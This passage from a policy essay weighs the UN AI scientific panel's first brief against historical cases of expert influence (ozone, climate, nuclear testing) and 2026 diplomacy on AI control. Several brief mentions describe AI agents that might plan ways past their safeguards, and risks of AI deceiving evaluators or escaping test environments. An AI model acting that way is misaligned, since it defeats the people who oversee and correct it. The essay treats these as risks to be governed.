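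The warnings about the future depend on this distinction. More capable agents might understand the safeguards around them and plan ways past them, and a failure at one company could spread to others and across borders. The incident makes these possibilities more credible, but a single case cannot show how often agents will behave this way. Bengio said in the release that it was not an isolated observation, but other cases would reveal little about frequency unless they were comparable.

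The press release sums up the findings with the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That wording is less careful than the approach the release describes, because "unravelling" implies a trend, and the incident showed only that safeguards had failed in one place.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, questioned why the panel had chosen this case first. That is a fair question, since the panel had named other subjects in July and had not published its method for ranking them. They also argued that the members had turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical puzzle about AI models and neglected established tools such as corporate liability. This criticism is only partly convincing. According to the release, the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked,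 and the members reviewed how aviation and medicine use incident reports and independent scrutiny. An agent can have a bad goal and its developer can also be careless, but it matters which explanation the panel puts first, because a government would respond to carelessness with liability rules and inspections, and to bad goals with research on training.

On the day of the release, several members also spoke against exaggeration. A reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity by 2030. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as if either killer robots are coming or nothing much matters. Bengio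 said that anyone who shouts very loudly can expect someone to shout back, and he distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree.

Barral's employer would benefit from a calmer debate, but that does not explain why the two co-chairs said much the same thing. Their remarks are compatible with the brief, since a person can think safeguards are failing without believing extinction is near. They agreed on how to talk about the danger, which is easier than agreeing on how serious it is.

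Experts outside the panel still disagreed about that in October. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures rather than existential risk, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. A later brief could set out both readings and the evidence that would help decide between them.

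As of early December 2026, the panel appears not to have published a second brief, and no member appears to have published a dissent from the first brief or the preliminary report. The preliminary report had no place for minority views, and a member who lost an argument would have reason to hesitate before publicly disagreeing with colleagues they will serve with until 2029. The lack of published dissent may therefore not mean that all 40 members are content.

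## Whether agreed findings change what governments do

Governments could ignore the panel even if all 40 members agreed with every sentence they have published. Political scientists disagree about why governments sometimes listen to experts, and the older cases give both sides some support.

### Experts or interests

In a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts influence governments. He described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to promote. He argued that governments turn to these experts when they are unsure which policy would serve their interests, often after a shock. The experts advise ministers or take government jobs, and bring the same ideas to several governments at once. Haas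 had seen this happen around the Mediterranean in the 1970s. Algeria at first regarded pollution controls as a threat to its industrialisation, but came to support them after marine scientists and environment officials gained influence there.

The rival view is that governments know what they want and use whichever findings suit them. In 1994 Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta predicted how countries would behave in environmental talks from how badly the pollution affected each country and how much it would cost to stop.

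| | Cheap to stop | Expensive to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Badly affected | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Little affected | Bystander | Dragger |

If they are right, a panel's report gives the pushers better arguments but has little effect on the draggers, who will quote its caveats.

The two views are hard to separate because governments often learn from scientists how badly a problem affects them. A government or company that changed its position after an assessment, even though its costs had stayed the same, would be better evidence for Haas.

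### Ozone and climate

Governments signed the ozone treaty, the usual example of science changing policy, before the science was settled. In March 1985 they agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research, without promising to cut CFC use. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. An international assessment in 1986 predicted serious depletion if CFC production kept growing, but nobody yet knew what had caused the Antarctic hole, and negotiators mostly left it out of their talks. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century, although substitutes for many uses did not yet exist.

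The clearest sign of scientific influence came six months later. On 4 March 1988 Du Pont told US senators that the evidence did not justify a rapid end to CFCs. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also fallen over the populated northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were probably the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A change in the company's costs is unlikely to explain a reversal within three weeks. In 1990 governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out.

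But national interests explain much of the rest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion even if it made the cuts alone. Britain and France had the same scientific assessment but resisted deep cuts in 1987, when their companies exported large amounts of CFCs. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for substitutes. The assessments seem to have determined when governments acted, and costs seem to have determined which governments led and which had to be paid to join. Countries have since phased out almost 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

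Climate scientists have had much less effect on what governments do, despite having more and firmer evidence. By 2019 annual global greenhouse gas emissions were about 54 per cent higher than in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. A handful of companies made most CFCs, but fossil fuels supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, so many more governments have a reason to delay. Haas also blamed the IPCC's design, and argued in 2004 that science has more influence when governments have less control over it. His argument is encouraging for the AI panel, but the cost of replacing fossil fuels seems a more convincing explanation.

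The IPCC's findings changed what governments promised. In 2018 it reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. The following year, Britain replaced its legal target of an 80 per cent cut by 2050 with one of net zero, on the advice of an official committee that had drawn heavily on the report. Other governments adopted similar dates. Some of these governments are likely to miss their targets, but the finding gave voters and courts a standard for judging them.

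### Bombs and blackouts

Governments set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996. They adopted the test-ban treaty in 1996, and from then through 2017, India, Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons on a total of ten days. The treaty can account for only part of the decline, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China each finished a last series of tests in 1996.

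The seismologists' agreement did not persuade the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued, among other things, that a country could hide small tests. The US National Academies reported on monitoring for such tests in 2002 and 2012, and the second report found that detection had improved substantially. The Senate has not voted again. Better monitoring removed much of the concern about hidden tests but did not affect other objections, such as that the United States should keep the option of testing.

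Shared measurements helped settle a dispute between the United States and Russia in 1997. That August, US officials suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used data from several countries to show that the tremor came from under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, so other governments did not have to rely on American or Russian claims. The US government eventually accepted that there had been no nuclear explosion at the site.

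Cyber negotiators had a worse start. Their report of July 2015 included a norm against damaging critical infrastructure. On 23 December that year, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for several hours, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks. Russia, whose expert had agreed to the norm, denied involvement.

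The norm has been more useful for condemning attacks than for preventing them. In May 2022 the European Union blamed Russia for an attack on a satellite network at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and said the attack went against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. This is a weak test of expert influence, because the norm was a rule, not a finding. The attackers already knew that a blackout does harm, and could not have learned anything they needed to know from an assessment.

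### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments first discussed the AI panel's findings together at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Those other groups did not all want the same kind of meeting. In Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), campaigners asked for agreed "red lines" around unacceptable uses of AI. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted companies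 to take part on an equal footing with governments.

The governments' ranking fits the interest-based view, since most countries have no leading AI developer to regulate but do lack computers and trained staff. The ranking is no evidence either way of the panel's influence, because submissions such as the campaigners', dated 30 April, were written before the preliminary report came out two months later. A change in the ranking before the next Dialogue would be better evidence.

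The co-chairs' summary, reproduced in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise if its opportunities are weighed against its risks, gaps in infrastructure and skills need sustained investment, human rights and especially children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would have disputed any of this before the panel existed. The list omits the panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities. Delegates also did not negotiate a declaration or set red lines.

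The panel's findings had a more visible effect on the practical proposals. It had reported that the world has over 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a proposal from Geneva to connect these efforts without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested starting with minimum compatibility by 2027, such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. These aims are modest, but countries can spot patterns in AI accidents more easily if they report them in the same format.

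The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### Washington and Beijing

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States opposed the Dialogue from the start, speaking against it at the Security Council the day before its launch in September 2025, while China supported it. But the United States endorsed the non-binding declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary arrangements while still opposing formal global ones.

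President Trump says that regulating AI would help China. His adviser David Sacks added in September that nobody could check whether China was keeping its promises. "We don't have trust and we can't verify", he said, as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks contrasted this with the Cold War, but American officials had much the same worry about nuclear tests in 1958, before the experts met. A panel could study whether governments can verify limits on AI, which is partly a technical question, without recommending any limits.

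China supports the UN process but also works through other bodies. Stokel-Walker reported that Chinese companies and institutes were prominent in the standards sessions at the ITU's July summit, where a state-backed Chinese academy was leading work on how to evaluate AI models. Technical standards can become binding in practice if buyers insist on them. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, with 29 founding members. The United States leads a rival group of 24, Pax Silica, which covers chips, minerals and other supplies for AI. By August only Kazakhstan had joined both, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*.

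The United States and China increasingly worry about the same AI risks. A Chinese standards committee has included among the risks AI systems that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, although only in guidance, according to The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In September the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that they notify each other of some AI security incidents. By late November they were working on a formal dialogue and an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

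Neither government appears to have cited the UN panel in any of this. That fits Haas's theory, since governments with leading AI companies and large agencies of their own need outside experts less. It also shows that rivals can recognise the same dangers without a joint assessment.

### A call for human control

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries behind it, though some newspapers counted 22 countries. The leaders included those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission.

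The signatories want developers to test advanced models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that none of this is binding and that the declaration does not define the thresholds.

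The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. This roughly fits the table of pushers and draggers, because mandatory testing would mostly burden companies outside the signatory countries. Canada and the United Arab Emirates are partial exceptions, since both signed and both have AI developers.

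Even the organisers were unsure about the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN system, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN's role. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take it up. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports an objection from Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, that a global agreement would take years, while governments could already enforce existing laws against AI companies. Governments can do both, but a long negotiation could give them an excuse to postpone enforcement.

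The declaration's signatories do not appear to cite the panel. They referred to recent incidents and to warnings from scientists and company leaders. The panel published its brief on AI agents the same day as the declaration, too late to have shaped it, though the panel and the signatories were both responding to the July breach. António Guterres welcomed the two documents together and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

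Other initiatives followed. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that governments, researchers and large AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Three weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The plan, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

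Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but the plan does not appear to rest on the panel's work. Leaders in 2026 seem to have reacted mainly to incidents and industry warnings. Haas would expect a shock like the July breach to increase demand for expert advice, but these governments did not wait for the panel to provide it.

### Do the other 191 countries matter?

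According to the panel, the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. Sceptics can reasonably question whether agreement among 193 states on the dangers matters when these two could ignore it.

The ozone treaty's ratification rule shows why this objection is strong. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Under a similar rule for AI computing power, the United States would meet the two-thirds requirement alone with its 75 per cent share, and the other 192 countries together could not meet it. An agreement that left out both powers could not limit how most advanced systems are trained, however many countries signed it.

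Including every country would also be very hard. According to Stokel-Walker, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the ITU's summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". A senior ITU official at the summit thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable for now.

But governments make many decisions about AI that don't involve training it. They choose systems for hospitals and schools, set rules for products that children use, and prepare for cyberattacks. Chatham House notes that many countries face a choice between closed US systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. Without agreed findings, a health ministry comparing them would have to rely heavily on the sellers and their governments. According to UN Transcripts, Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June that developing countries know best what it is like to rely on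 technology they cannot examine for themselves, built and controlled by others.

This is a good argument for an independent assessment, but the assessment doesn't need the endorsement of 193 governments. The ministry can use a sound finding about a chatbot's safety even if the United States rejects it. Wider agreement matters more for measures that work only if many countries carry them out in the same way, such as incident reporting.

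The AI panel has no laboratories and relies heavily on evidence from developers, so it can offer governments an independent reading of that evidence but cannot collect its own. In 1997, by contrast, seismologists could use measurements from stations in other countries to check an American accusation against Russia. The September signatories asked for countries in every region to have access to trusted ways of evaluating AI. If governments paid for such evaluations, the panel could compare the companies' results with tests run by others.
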